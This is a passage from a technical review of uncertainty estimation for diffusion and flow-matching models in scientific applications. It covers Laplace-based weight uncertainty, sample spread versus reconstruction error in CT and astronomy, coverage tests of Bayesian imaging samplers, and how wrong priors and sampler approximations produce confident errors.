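| Corrected with dropout | 87.2% | 94.3% |

The dropout correction also helped on GEOM-Drugs, where it raised the share of stable atoms from 81.3% to 83.5%.

Dropout's advantage may not come entirely from a better uncertainty estimate. The network also used dropout during training, while the 82.0% is a published figure for the original EDM. The theory is also debatable because it treats the denoiser's error as independent Gaussian noise at every step. A single trained network makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, and adding less noise does not remove a consistent error. The test also compares samplers, so it doesn't show whether the most uncertain molecules are the unstable ones.

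### Time series and the choice of weights

Gupta and colleagues argue that a score based only on a network's last layer misses uncertainty from earlier layers. Their method, FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator), varies weights from every layer and excludes the sampler's noise.

FLARE starts from the covariance of the weights, $\Sigma_\theta$, which comes from a Laplace approximation. It also needs the parameter Jacobian $J_t$, the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's outputs with respect to its weights. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the noise estimate changes by about $J_t\delta$, and the covariance of that change is $J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$. The sampler multiplies the current state by $a_t$ and the noise estimate by $b_t$. Variances scale with the squares of these factors, which gives the recursion

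$$\Sigma_{t-1}=a_t^2\,\Sigma_t+b_t^2\,J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$$

The covariance starts at zero ($\Sigma_T = 0$) because every version of the network receives the same initial noise. The sample's score is the sum of the diagonal of $\Sigma_0$, the covariance after the last step.

When different weights shift the state at one step, they also change the denoiser's input, and therefore its output, at the next step. FLARE's recursion leaves out this effect, which Lao Beyer and Karaman include through the Jacobian with respect to the input. Gupta and colleagues also drop the covariance between the shifted state and the newest change. They estimated this term by simulation and found that it altered the score by less than 0.03%.

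A method that covers only last-layer uncertainty can miss most of the variance in a denoiser's output. Suppose one weight in the last layer and one in an earlier layer are uncertain, each with a variance of 0.01. If the output changes by 1 per unit of the last-layer weight and by 5 per unit of the earlier one, they contribute variances of 0.01 and 0.25. The total is 0.26, but a last-layer method gives only 0.01.

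The covariance matrix for all $p$ weights in the network would be enormous, so FLARE picks $m$ of them uniformly at random. It computes the curvature matrix of the training loss for those $m$ weights, inverts it, and keeps only the matching columns of $J_t$.

Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on the relative error of the one-step variance that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of weights. The proof requires at least as many weights as there are values in the training data. One of their models has 72,496 weights, but its training set has 640,000 values (8,000 sequences of 80 values each). The guarantee therefore does not cover that model if the curvature is computed from the full training set.

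In the example with nine clusters of points, the network has 7,810 weights, only 66 of them in the last layer. BayesDiff and a last-layer version of FLARE both gave low uncertainty to points between the clusters, so filtering left many of them. FLARE itself gave these points high uncertainty, so filtering removed them. The evidence is a set of plots, but the difference is clear.

The main experiments use three kinds of artificial time series: sine waves that may be upside down, "chirps" whose frequency rises, and damped waves that fade out. The researchers kept the least uncertain quarter of the generated chirps and the least uncertain half of the other two kinds. They then trained another network, a discriminator, to tell generated series from real ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so if filtering reduces the discriminator's accuracy from 70% to 55%, the gap falls from 20 points to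 5, and filtering has closed 75% of it.

| Gap closed | BayesDiff | Last-layer version | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

(For the damped waves, the paper's text gives 76% for FLARE instead of 85%.)

FLARE did best in all three tests. The last-layer version also beat BayesDiff in two of them, which suggests that excluding the sampler's noise helps even without the earlier layers. But the networks are thousands of times smaller than current image models, and the data allow a stronger check than the discriminator. Since the equations behind the series are known, one could fit the right type of curve to each generated series and measure the misfit, which would show whether the series with the highest scores are the ones that don't follow the equations.

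### Cell images, where low uncertainty is the warning

In drug research, a generative model can predict from a picture of untreated cells how they would look after a treatment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging*, use a flow-matching model with random noise added along the way. For each input, they draw four sets of weights by dropout and generate four images with each set. They take the average variance within a set as the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the four set means as the epistemic uncertainty.

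With so few images, disagreement between sets of weights is hard to separate from random variation between images. If single images have a variance of 4, the mean of four independent images has a variance of 1, so the means will scatter even when all sets of weights agree exactly. Wu and colleagues reduce this effect by generating images in pairs, reversing the sign of the first image's random noise to generate the second. Much of the noise then cancels in the pair's average.

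This study flags images with *low* uncertainty as unreliable, whereas the other studies flag those with high uncertainty. It found that the model tends to become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so its outputs vary less. Rejecting the most uncertain images would therefore mostly discard the better ones.

The "unreliable" labels need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues compared inputs like the training data with inputs from new conditions, such as another cell line, and measured each output's error. They kept only clearly good images from the familiar group, with errors at least half a standard deviation below the mean, and only clearly bad images from the unfamiliar group, with errors at least half a standard deviation above the mean.

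The test therefore contains no bad outputs from familiar inputs and no good outputs from unfamiliar ones, so a score that only detected unfamiliar inputs could get a perfect result. The errors are also measured roughly. For BBBC021, a collection of breast cancer cell images, each prediction's error is its distance in feature space from a randomly chosen real image of different treated cells.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test without removing any images, so the label only records whether the input was unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC when low uncertainty counts as the warning. JUMP is a second collection of cell images.

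| New condition | Epistemic, ambiguous images removed | Epistemic, all images | Aleatoric, ambiguous images removed | Aleatoric, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBC021, new drugs and brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| BBBC021, new brightness | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| JUMP, new cell line | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| JUMP, new brightness | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| JUMP, new plates | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

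Removing the ambiguous images raised the epistemic score's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.13. For new plates (the trays that hold the cells), the score lost nearly all of its apparent success when the ambiguous images were included again. The model performed well despite this mild change, so there was little error to detect.

The aleatoric score also changes direction. For the brightness change in JUMP, its AUROC is far below 0.5, so high uncertainty was the warning sign there. A user who doesn't know how a new image differs from the training data can't tell whether a high or low score is the warning sign.

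### Engineering designs

In inverse design, an engineer specifies a performance, such as the lift and drag of a wing section, and the model generates a shape to match. The model will produce a shape even when no shape can achieve that performance. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (De Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk, 2026) presents a flow-matching model with a check for such impossible requests.

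The model starts from random noise and the requested performance values, and is trained to turn the noise into a design and the performance values into exact zeros. When it generates a design, the outputs that should be zero are usually slightly off. The sum of their squares is the score, called zero-deviation, which takes no extra computation. A related score, self-consistency, measures how far the requested performance is from the performance recovered by running the model backwards from the design, with the near-zeros replaced by exact zeros.

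De Campos and colleagues tested the scores by generating one design for each of 1,000 requests and rejecting the most uncertain 20%. They compared zero-deviation with the disagreement among five separately trained models about the design's performance. DTLZ is a mathematical test problem with an exact formula for performance, while the turbine and airfoil tests use a second trained model in place of the simulator. The AUROC columns report a separate test of how well the score separates requests outside the training data from those inside it.

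| Task | Error cut by zero-deviation | Error cut by ensemble | Error cut by perfect rejection | AUROC, requests near the training data | AUROC, distant requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 27% | 8% | 49% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil | 14% | 18% | 57% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DTLZ, 12 parameters | 20% | 3% | 41% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| DTLZ, 24 parameters | 8% | 13% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| DTLZ, 50 parameters | 17% | −1% | 37% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
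| DTLZ, 100 parameters | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Zero-deviation reduced the error in every task, by between a fifth and a little over half of the reduction that perfect rejection would achieve. The ensemble was better in two tasks and nearly useless in three. Self-consistency gave similar results to zero-deviation.

Detection improved steadily as requests moved further from the closest training example. "Near" requests are 2–8% of the label range away, and "distant" ones at least 15%. For airfoils, zero-deviation also detected physically impossible requests, such as negative drag, with an AUROC above 0.98. It is much less effective at identifying the worst designs for ordinary requests, where its Pearson correlation with the error was between 0.20 and 0.60.

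### Speech and kernel entropy

A generated recording of a sentence has no single correct version, because people can read the same words in many acceptable ways. One can still compare the model's recordings with a real one. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, builds on proper scores, which are losses that a model minimises by predicting the true distribution. For images, audio and text, Gruber uses a kernel score, which needs only samples from the model. A kernel $k(a,b)$ measures how similar two outputs are. For a real recording $y$ and independent model samples $X$ and $X'$, the loss is

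$$S = k(y,y)-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,y)]+\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]$$

The kernel entropy, $-\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]$, does not depend on the real recording and is higher when the samples differ more. If the real recording comes from the model's own distribution and $k(y,y)=1$, the expected loss is exactly 1 plus the kernel entropy, so the kernel entropy predicts the average loss, as with posterior variance and denoising error.

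Suppose the kernel is 1 for two recordings with the same intonation and 0 otherwise, and the model produces rising intonation half the time and falling intonation the other half. The kernel entropy is −0.5. If the real speaker's intonation rises, the loss is 0.5, as predicted. If it is flat, which the model never produces, the loss is 1.5, but the kernel entropy is still −0.5.

The term $\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]$ appears in the loss and the kernel entropy with opposite signs, so it can't by itself make them rise together. They can rise together only if the samples also resemble the real recording less when they vary more. The correlation between kernel entropy and measured loss is therefore a meaningful test for a speech model.

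### Which signals carry over between fields

Varying the model's weights gave a useful signal for small molecules and simple time series, but the filter based on it failed for larger molecules. For cell images, it worked only when low uncertainty was treated as the warning sign. Ensemble disagreement was unreliable for engineering designs. Zero-deviation was more consistent, but only in design tasks and with a model built to provide it.

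Most of these signals can help improve a large batch of outputs but are too weak to reject a single output with confidence. The clearest exception is when a request is far outside the training data. Before using a score in a new field, a laboratory would need examples of known failures to set a threshold and to learn whether to reject high or low scores.

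## Does the spread of repeated reconstructions track their error?

Researchers most commonly map uncertainty in imaging by running a generative model many times on the same measurement, with fresh noise each time, to get a set of slightly different reconstructions. They present the average as the result and the standard deviation at each pixel as the uncertainty map. This method needs no Jacobian and no change to the network.

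For one pixel with true value $x^*$, let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the reconstructed values and $m$ their average. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_k (x_k-x^*)^2=(m-x^*)^2+\frac1N\sum_k (x_k-m)^2$$

The left side is the typical squared error of a single reconstruction. The last term is the squared spread, and averaging removes exactly this part of the error. The remaining term, $(m-x^*)^2$, is the squared error that all the reconstructions share.

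If the model draws from the exact posterior over outputs, the true value behaves like one more draw. The squared error the draws share then about equals their squared spread on average, so a wide spread goes with a large error. Averaging ten exact draws should cut the squared error by 45% compared with a single draw. Samplers used in practice only approximate the posterior, so researchers have to check whether these results hold for them.

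### Three favourable results

The highest correlation comes from astronomy. In *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe*, Zhao, Scognamiglio and colleagues (2026) reconstruct where dark matter lies from the way its gravity distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. They trained a diffusion model on simulated universes and drew 128 reconstructions from each simulated survey. They sorted the voxels into bins by their standard deviation across the reconstructions and computed the average absolute error in each bin. Spread and error had a correlation of 0.92. An earlier method, which uses an ensemble of neural networks, reached 0.90.

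Four of the six test volumes came from the same simulated cosmology as the training data. The other two came from a universe with massless neutrinos, where the density varies more strongly, but the researchers give no separate correlation for them.

The correlation of 0.92 is probably across bins, not individual voxels. If errors are Gaussian, even perfect standard deviations can't have a correlation above 0.80 with the absolute errors at single voxels. Averaging within bins removes most of the random variation in those errors. For example, if the standard deviations vary from voxel to voxel by half their mean, perfect values would have a correlation of only 0.51 with the absolute errors at single voxels, but nearly 1 with the bin averages.

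The survey also contained little information about depth. At full resolution, the average reconstruction had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.27 with the true density. Much of the spread may therefore reflect what the model learned in training about how much matter generally varies in different parts of the volume. Zhao and colleagues also expect the intervals in their dark-matter study to be well calibrated on real data, but a correlation can't establish this.

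Real measurements gave a lower but still substantial correlation. In *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*, Barba, Kirschner and Béjar (2026) reconstructed walnuts from 20 X-ray views instead of the 1,200 in a full scan. They trained their model on 37 walnuts and tested it on five others from the same collection, so the test data closely resembled the training data. Across voxels, the spread had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 and a Spearman correlation of 0.735 with the absolute error.

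The spread was best at finding the largest errors. Its AUROC was 0.96 for the worst 5% of voxels and 0.82 for the worst 25%. At the threshold that Barba and colleagues consider optimal, it flagged 91.3% of the worst 5% and 9.2% of the rest. Because there are 19 times as many voxels in the rest, only about a third of the flagged voxels were in the worst 5%. Empty background can inflate such scores, and the researchers give no separate result for the nut without the surrounding air.

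Two of their other results suggest that the spread was only a little over half the right size. The line they fitted to the data puts the absolute error at about 1.42 times the standard deviation, whereas Gaussian errors with that standard deviation would give about 0.8. Averaging ten reconstructions cut the squared error by about 19%, rather than the 45% expected if the spread were the right size.

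In *IRSDE-Despeckle*, Chen, Wu and Luke (2026) instead measured the disagreement between separately trained models. Their diffusion model removes speckle, the grainy pattern in ultrasound images. Since speckle-free ultrasound images don't exist, they used MRI slices as the clean images and simulated ultrasound images from them. They trained five models, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and took the variance of the five outputs as the uncertainty.

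The 400 test images came from an MRI collection of uterine tumours, while the training images showed knees, livers, brains and breasts. The anatomy was therefore new to the models, but the simulator and the ultrasound probe were the same. Across images, the variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the mean squared error.

This result concerns flagging a bad image. Chen and colleagues averaged over each image because large uniform backgrounds could have dominated a pixel-by-pixel correlation, and they offer only examples for locating errors within an image. It is also unclear how much of the variance is epistemic, since part of it comes from random sampling unless all five runs use the same noise. When the researchers simulated two very different probes, the squared error roughly doubled for one and more than doubled for the other, but they do not report whether the variance also rose.

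### Weak correlation inside the object

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error*, examined how such correlations change when the background is left out. In most of their tests, they represent a CT volume as the sum of tens of thousands of soft-edged blobs fitted to 25 X-ray views of one object, without a generative model. They get an uncertainty map either by treating each blob's density as random or by comparing five separate fits. The table gives the median Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error across 15 objects.

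| Voxels compared | Random densities | Five separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole volume | 0.846 | 0.849 |
| Denser than 1% of the peak | 0.231 | 0.359 |
| Denser than 2% of the peak | 0.189 | 0.267 |
| Denser than 5% of the peak | 0.108 | 0.199 |
| Denser than 10% of the peak | 0.104 | 0.164 |

The correlation falls sharply even with the loosest definition of the object. Errors at the outer edge do not fully explain the fall, because the correlation was still just 0.197 in a related check limited to voxels more than five steps inside the object.

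To find out where the high whole-volume figure comes from, the researchers apply the law of total covariance to regions of the image. They divide the voxels into background, object and the faint voxels in between. With $s$ for the uncertainty, $e$ for the error and $G$ for the region,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)=\mathbb{E}_G\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,e\mid G)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_G\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid G],\,\mathbb{E}[e\mid G]\big)$$

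The term with the expectation outside measures how well uncertainty tracks error among voxels in the same region. The last term uses only the regional averages, so it is large whenever the object has both more uncertainty and more error, on average, than the background.

Suppose half the voxels are background, with an average uncertainty of 1 and an average error of 1, and the other half are object, with averages of 5 and 9. Each region's average uncertainty is 2 away from the overall mean and its average error is 4 away, so the between-region covariance is 2 × 4 = 8. If the covariance inside each region is 2, the total covariance is 10, and 80% of it comes from the difference between object and background.

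In the real volumes, the median between-region share for the random-density method was 81.4%. This is a share of the covariance, not of the Spearman correlation, so it can't be subtracted from the figures in the table. But it shows that most of the agreement came from a contrast visible without an uncertainty map.

Inside the object, error shared across the five separate fits made up 89% of the squared error, compared with the 60% expected from five exact posterior draws. The uncertainty from random densities correlated at 0.427 with the disagreement between repeated fits, but at only 0.101 with their shared error.

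The study tested a diffusion model on eight human CT volumes with simulated X-ray views. Inside the body, the spread of the diffusion samples had a median Spearman correlation of 0.376 with the error of their average. This is clearly higher than the blob model's median correlation with its own error on human volumes, which was between 0.045 and 0.068. It is about half the correlation Barba and colleagues found for walnuts, though the objects, models and masks all differ.

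When Zhao and colleagues compared the same diffusion maps with the error of the blob reconstruction, the correlation fell to 0.175. The correlation should have fallen less if the maps mainly marked places that are hard for any method. A hospital that computes a spread map with one method and lays it over an image from another would therefore lose much of the information. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the diffusion model's spread and average come from the same samples.

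The CT researchers also trained a separate model to predict the error at each voxel. Its inputs included local image features, differences from older reconstruction methods, and mismatches with the measured X-rays. Across the 15 objects, its predictions had a mean correlation of about 0.40 with the actual error inside the object, compared with 0.136 for the uncertainty alone. Removing the uncertainty from the inputs lowered the correlation by less than 0.01, so for the blob model, the uncertainty map added very little information about the errors beyond what the other inputs provided.

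### The same network can produce different spreads

The spread also depends on how the sampler brings in the measurement. Some models receive the measurement as an input during training. Others start from an unconditional diffusion model and steer it during generation. For a measurement $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The denoiser provides the score of $x_t$. The remaining term describes how a change in the noisy image would affect the probability of the measurement. Computing it exactly would require averaging over every clean image that could have led to $x_t$. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a widely used method, replaces those clean images with the denoiser's single estimate. It adjusts the noisy image so that this estimate fits the measurement better, and the user tunes the size of the adjustment.

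The spread can differ greatly between methods. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) compares 50 samples from DPS with 50 from StableSR, a diffusion model trained to sharpen images. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR, almost nine times as much. The two methods use different networks, and at most one of these figures can be right, though neither is known to be.

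Barba and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they changed the sampler but kept the trained network. In reconstructions from 30 views, averaging ten samples from their usual sampler cut the squared error by 37%. They then replaced the sampler's steering step with one that also penalises differences between neighbouring slices. Single reconstructions were just as close to the truth, but averaging cut the squared error by only 6%, because the new step leads every run to almost the same answer, whatever noise it starts from.

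As with a higher weight in classifier-free guidance, the smaller spread does not mean a smaller error.

### Do 90% regions contain the truth 90% of the time?

Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested five methods by repeating the same experiment many times:

1. Pick a photograph at random from a test set.
2. Blur it slightly and add noise.
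3. Run the method on the result, and compute a region that should contain the original photograph with a probability of, say, 90%.
4. Check whether it does.

The experiment comprised 2,500 repetitions and took about 1,100 hours on graphics processors. For three of the methods, including the diffusion model, the region was a ball around the average reconstruction, just large enough to hold 90% of the method's samples. For the other two, the region consisted of the images to which the method assigns the highest probability.

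The table shows how often the region contained the original. It also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of accuracy that rises by 10 dB when the squared error falls to a tenth.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 99% | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothness model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Total variation (favours flat areas with sharp edges) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 |
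| Small learned model with a convexity constraint | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 |
| Sampler built on a denoising network (PnP-ULA) | 89.6% | 90.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| Diffusion model (DDRM) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 43.0 |

DDRM, which steers a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs, gave by far the most accurate images, but its regions almost never contained the original image. (The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because the older methods worked on greyscale images.) Total variation was much less accurate, but its regions were so large that they always contained the original. Thong and colleagues argue that this makes total variation more reliable than DDRM for judging uncertainty.

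The coverage of the learned convex model and PnP-ULA barely changes as the target rises from 80% to 99%. Their regions are too large at 80% and too small at 99%, and happen to be about the right size at 90%.

DDRM's near-zero coverage does not measure how far off its spread was, because a test on whole images is extremely strict. A colour image of this size has 27,648 values. If their errors were independent, nearly all samples would lie at almost the same distance from their average, and a spread only 1% too small would reduce coverage from 90% to about 14%. Drawing only 100 samples per image has a similar effect, because their average lies slightly closer to the samples than to the truth. Together, these two effects would produce coverage close to DDRM's at every target in the table. Errors in real images are correlated, which makes the test less strict, so the spread was probably more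 than 1% too small. Estimating the size of the shortfall requires a test on individual pixels.

As Thong and colleagues point out, this coverage is also an average over images, so overconfidence on some can offset excessive caution on others.

Holden, Pereyra and Zygalakis (2021) had a more encouraging result on a much easier problem in *Bayesian Imaging with Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks*. They used a variational autoencoder trained on small images of handwritten digits. Its codes have only 12 numbers, so they could sample the posterior with a slow method that provably converges to the right distribution. They found the resulting probabilities remarkably accurate. Diffusion samplers for large images have no comparable guarantee.

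### Later tests of diffusion samplers

When a sampler fails on photographs, the cause could be the network or the sampling method. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) separates the two by using artificial signals with a known distribution. This allows a standard statistical method to draw samples from the correct posterior and to replace the trained denoiser with an ideal one. The benchmark covers three common samplers and four inverse problems, and none of the samplers produced calibrated samples.

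*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) also uses cases with a known posterior, but checks the intermediate steps of generation. At every step, three existing samplers produced distributions much further from the correct one than the paper's own method did. The errors therefore arise during sampling, not just in the final image.

*Radio-Interferometric Image Reconstruction with Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models* (2026) applies DDRM to simulated radio telescope observations of galaxies and divides the error at each pixel by the standard deviation of 128 reconstructions. The ratio reached 8 in places where the method had missed faint parts of a galaxy. If the errors were Gaussian and the spread correct, a ratio that high would practically never occur. The spread therefore gave too little warning of the missing structure, and the study concludes that it can't serve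 as an uncertainty for the image.

DDRM was overconfident in particle physics too. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) fills in missing readings from a detector that measures the energy of particles. DDRM's intervals contained the true energy less often than they should, while two other diffusion samplers, RePaint and GGD, were better calibrated. Some of the worst results in this field may therefore be due more to DDRM than to diffusion models in general.

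The spread can also overstate the error. *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) estimates the state of the power system from inconsistent records, with 1,024 draws for each point in time. The test leaves out signals that hardly vary, since any method would cover them and they would raise the average coverage. Even so, in part of the test the intervals contained the true value more often than stated. Such intervals are safer for an operator to use than DDRM's, but they lead to some unnecessary caution.

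## Why can a model be wrong with low uncertainty?

An imperfect sampler can produce intervals that miss the truth, but even a model that samples exactly and applies Bayes' rule correctly can give a badly wrong answer with low uncertainty. This can happen because the calculation assumes that the true signal came from the distribution the model learned in training, called the prior.

### A wrong prior

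Suppose the training signals follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement $y$ adds Gaussian noise that also has variance 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=\frac{y}{2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(x\mid y)=\frac12$$

The ideal denoiser is a straight line with slope 1/2, so its Jacobian gives the same variance for every measurement.

If the true signal is 10 and the measurement is exactly 10, the estimate is 5 with a stated standard deviation of 0.71, so the error is about seven stated standard deviations. The variance and the Jacobian are the same as at $y=0$.

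The measurement itself reveals the problem. Under the model, $y$ has a variance of 2, because the signal and the noise each contribute 1. A measurement of 10 is therefore about seven standard deviations from zero, and the model would produce one that extreme about once in 650 billion tries. The posterior variance does not reflect this. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of $y$ to make the posterior over outputs add up to 1, which removes the information about how surprising the measurement was.

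An ensemble helps only a little. Suppose several models each fit a mean and a variance to their own 10,000 training signals. The standard deviation across their estimates is about 0.006 at $y=1$ and about 0.036 at $y=10$. This sixfold rise in disagreement could help rank measurements by how suspicious they are, but the disagreement is 140 times too small as an estimate of the error.

More measurements would correct this particular error. After 99 independent measurements that average 10, the estimate is 9.9 and the stated standard deviation is 0.1. This works only because a Gaussian prior gives every value some probability. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) points out that the prior determines the largest set of values the posterior can contain. If the prior rules out 10, the posterior will too, however much data there is.

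The posterior variance is the same for every measurement only in the Gaussian case. With other priors, a wrong prior can make the variance shrink for some measurements, as in the example where the signal is either +1 or −1. This can also happen when the signal is continuous. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a measurement of 0.5 gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1. A measurement of 3 concentrates the posterior just below 1 and reduces its standard deviation to about 0.005.

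*Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) instead treats the posterior variance as an estimate of how wrong the prior is, on the grounds that the variance becomes inflated when the true parameters lie outside the training range. This may well happen when a trained network is given measurements unlike any in its training data, but it depends on how the network extrapolates and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

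The variance still means the same thing with a learned prior. It describes the errors one would see if the true signals came from that prior, even when they don't.

In science, the training signals often come from simulations. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, warn that priors trained on simulations inherit the simulator's errors and can lead researchers to underestimate uncertainty. For example, astronomers have imaged the black hole M87* with a prior trained on physical simulations. When Wang and Bouman allowed for extra spots of light, the real data pointed to one southwest of the ring on all four observation days. The reconstruction based on the simulations alone did not contain this spot.

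### How a small error in the prior becomes a large error in the answer

A learned prior is never exactly right, so it matters how much of its error reaches the posterior over outputs. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, present a bound in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the true prior $P$ and the learned prior $\tilde P$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then their posteriors for a measurement $y$ satisfy

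$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{y},\tilde P^{y})\le 2\,\kappa_y\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\kappa_y$ depends on the measurement process and the true prior. A short calculation shows that the bound holds with

$$\kappa_y=\frac{\max_x\,p(y\mid x)}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[p(y\mid x)\big]}$$

The numerator is the probability density of the measurement under the signal that fits it best, and the denominator is the measurement's density averaged over all true signals. The factor is therefore small for common measurements and large for rare ones.

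Suppose that one signal in every 1,000 in the Gaussian example equals 10, but the model has learned only the Gaussian, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. For a measurement of 0, $\kappa_y$ is about 1.4, and the model's posterior is within 0.003 of the correct one in total variation. For a measurement of 10, $\kappa_y$ is about 1,000 and the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because total variation cannot exceed 1. The true distance is in fact about 1, because the correct posterior puts almost all its probability on 10, while the model's is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

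Tests that average over many signals would barely detect these errors. The coverage of the model's 90% intervals would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though the intervals miss nearly all the rare signals.

In *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Hosseini and Huang (2026) prove a similar bound for Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The constant in their bound also depends on the measurement and can be very large when the measurement is improbable under either prior. Both bounds are therefore useful for ordinary inputs but guarantee very little for unusual ones.

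Precise measurements do not remove the problem. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) shows that a more concentrated posterior is more sensitive to errors in the prior. In the original Gaussian example at $y=0$, cutting the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises $\kappa_y$ from 1.4 to 10. This is compatible with the repair by 99 measurements, because the total variation distance between two narrow distributions is at its maximum if they do not overlap, however close together they lie.

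### Errors from the sampler

The bound so far assumes exact sampling from the model's posterior. Cheng and colleagues add a second term, $\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}$, for the sampler's error, which remains even if the prior is perfect. This brings the total to $2\kappa_y\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{samp}}$.

*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* isolates the sampler's error by using artificial priors whose exact score is known, so a badly trained network cannot be the cause. Its reference method replaces the prior with a list of $N$ example signals $x^{(i)}$. The distribution of noisy states at any step, given the measurement, is then a weighted sum of Gaussians:

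$$p(x_t\mid y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\mathcal N\big(x_t;\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)},(1-\bar\alpha_t)I\big),\qquad v_i\propto p(y\mid x^{(i)})$$

Examples that would probably have produced the measurement get large weights, and the others get almost no weight. With more examples, this weighted approximation gets closer to the correct distribution. It needs the most examples near the end of sampling, when little noise is left to fill the gaps between them.

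The samplers under test approximate the effect of the measurement in one of two ways. Point approximations, such as DPS, use only the denoiser's single estimate. Gaussian approximations put a bell curve around that estimate, with a width either preset or computed from the Jacobian.

Both approximations can go wrong in a simple example. Suppose the signal is either +1 or −1, and a measurement with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 reads +1, so the signal is almost certainly +1. The table shows how strongly the measurement should pull a half-finished sample towards +1, and how strongly it does under each approximation, when the diffusion noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The Gaussian column uses the exact variance from the Jacobian.

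| Noisy state | Correct pull | Gaussian approximation | Point approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 400 |
| −1 | 8.0 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

At 0, the point approximation pulls the sample a hundred times too strongly because it ignores that the clean signal could still be −1 or +1. At −1, both approximations lose most of the pull that should bring the sample back. The denoiser assigns almost all the probability to −1, and neither approximation preserves the small remaining chance of +1, the only value that fits the measurement. From then on, the sampler behaves almost as if there were no measurement, and it may finish with a clean −1.

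In the study, Gaussian approximations produced such hallucinations even when the measurement was linear and the correct posterior had a single peak, as long as the prior had several. The study attributes them to an inflated covariance at intermediate steps, which lets some samples drift far from anything consistent with the measurement. With nonlinear measurements, where only the point approximations apply, DPS sometimes missed whole peaks of the posterior or gave them the wrong weights. Tuning its step size helped in several cases, but too large a value could make all the samples collapse onto one peak, in some cases a false one.

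Stray samples from a Gaussian approximation widen the spread, which gives the user some warning, but a missed peak narrows it. When every sample lands on the same false peak, the spread is small even though the error is large.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not detect these errors. The experiments used the exact score, so there was no uncertainty about the weights, and an ensemble of perfect networks would have made the same mistakes. The test problems were small and artificial, however, so the results show how the errors arise but not how common they are in real data such as medical scans.

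### Information missing from the measurement

Suppose only two brain scans are realistic. Scan A shows a healthy brain, and scan B shows one with a small cyst. The scanner's raw measurements for the two differ by less than the noise. A good method would return A on some runs and B on others. A method that always returns A has no spread in its outputs and fits every measurement, but it misses every cyst.

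*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper defines the feasible set as all the realistic signals that could have produced a given measurement, and the set's diameter as the largest distance between any two of them. A method is consistent if measuring its reconstructions again would give the original measurement, up to noise. A hallucination is a realistic but false detail, which may be something added or removed.

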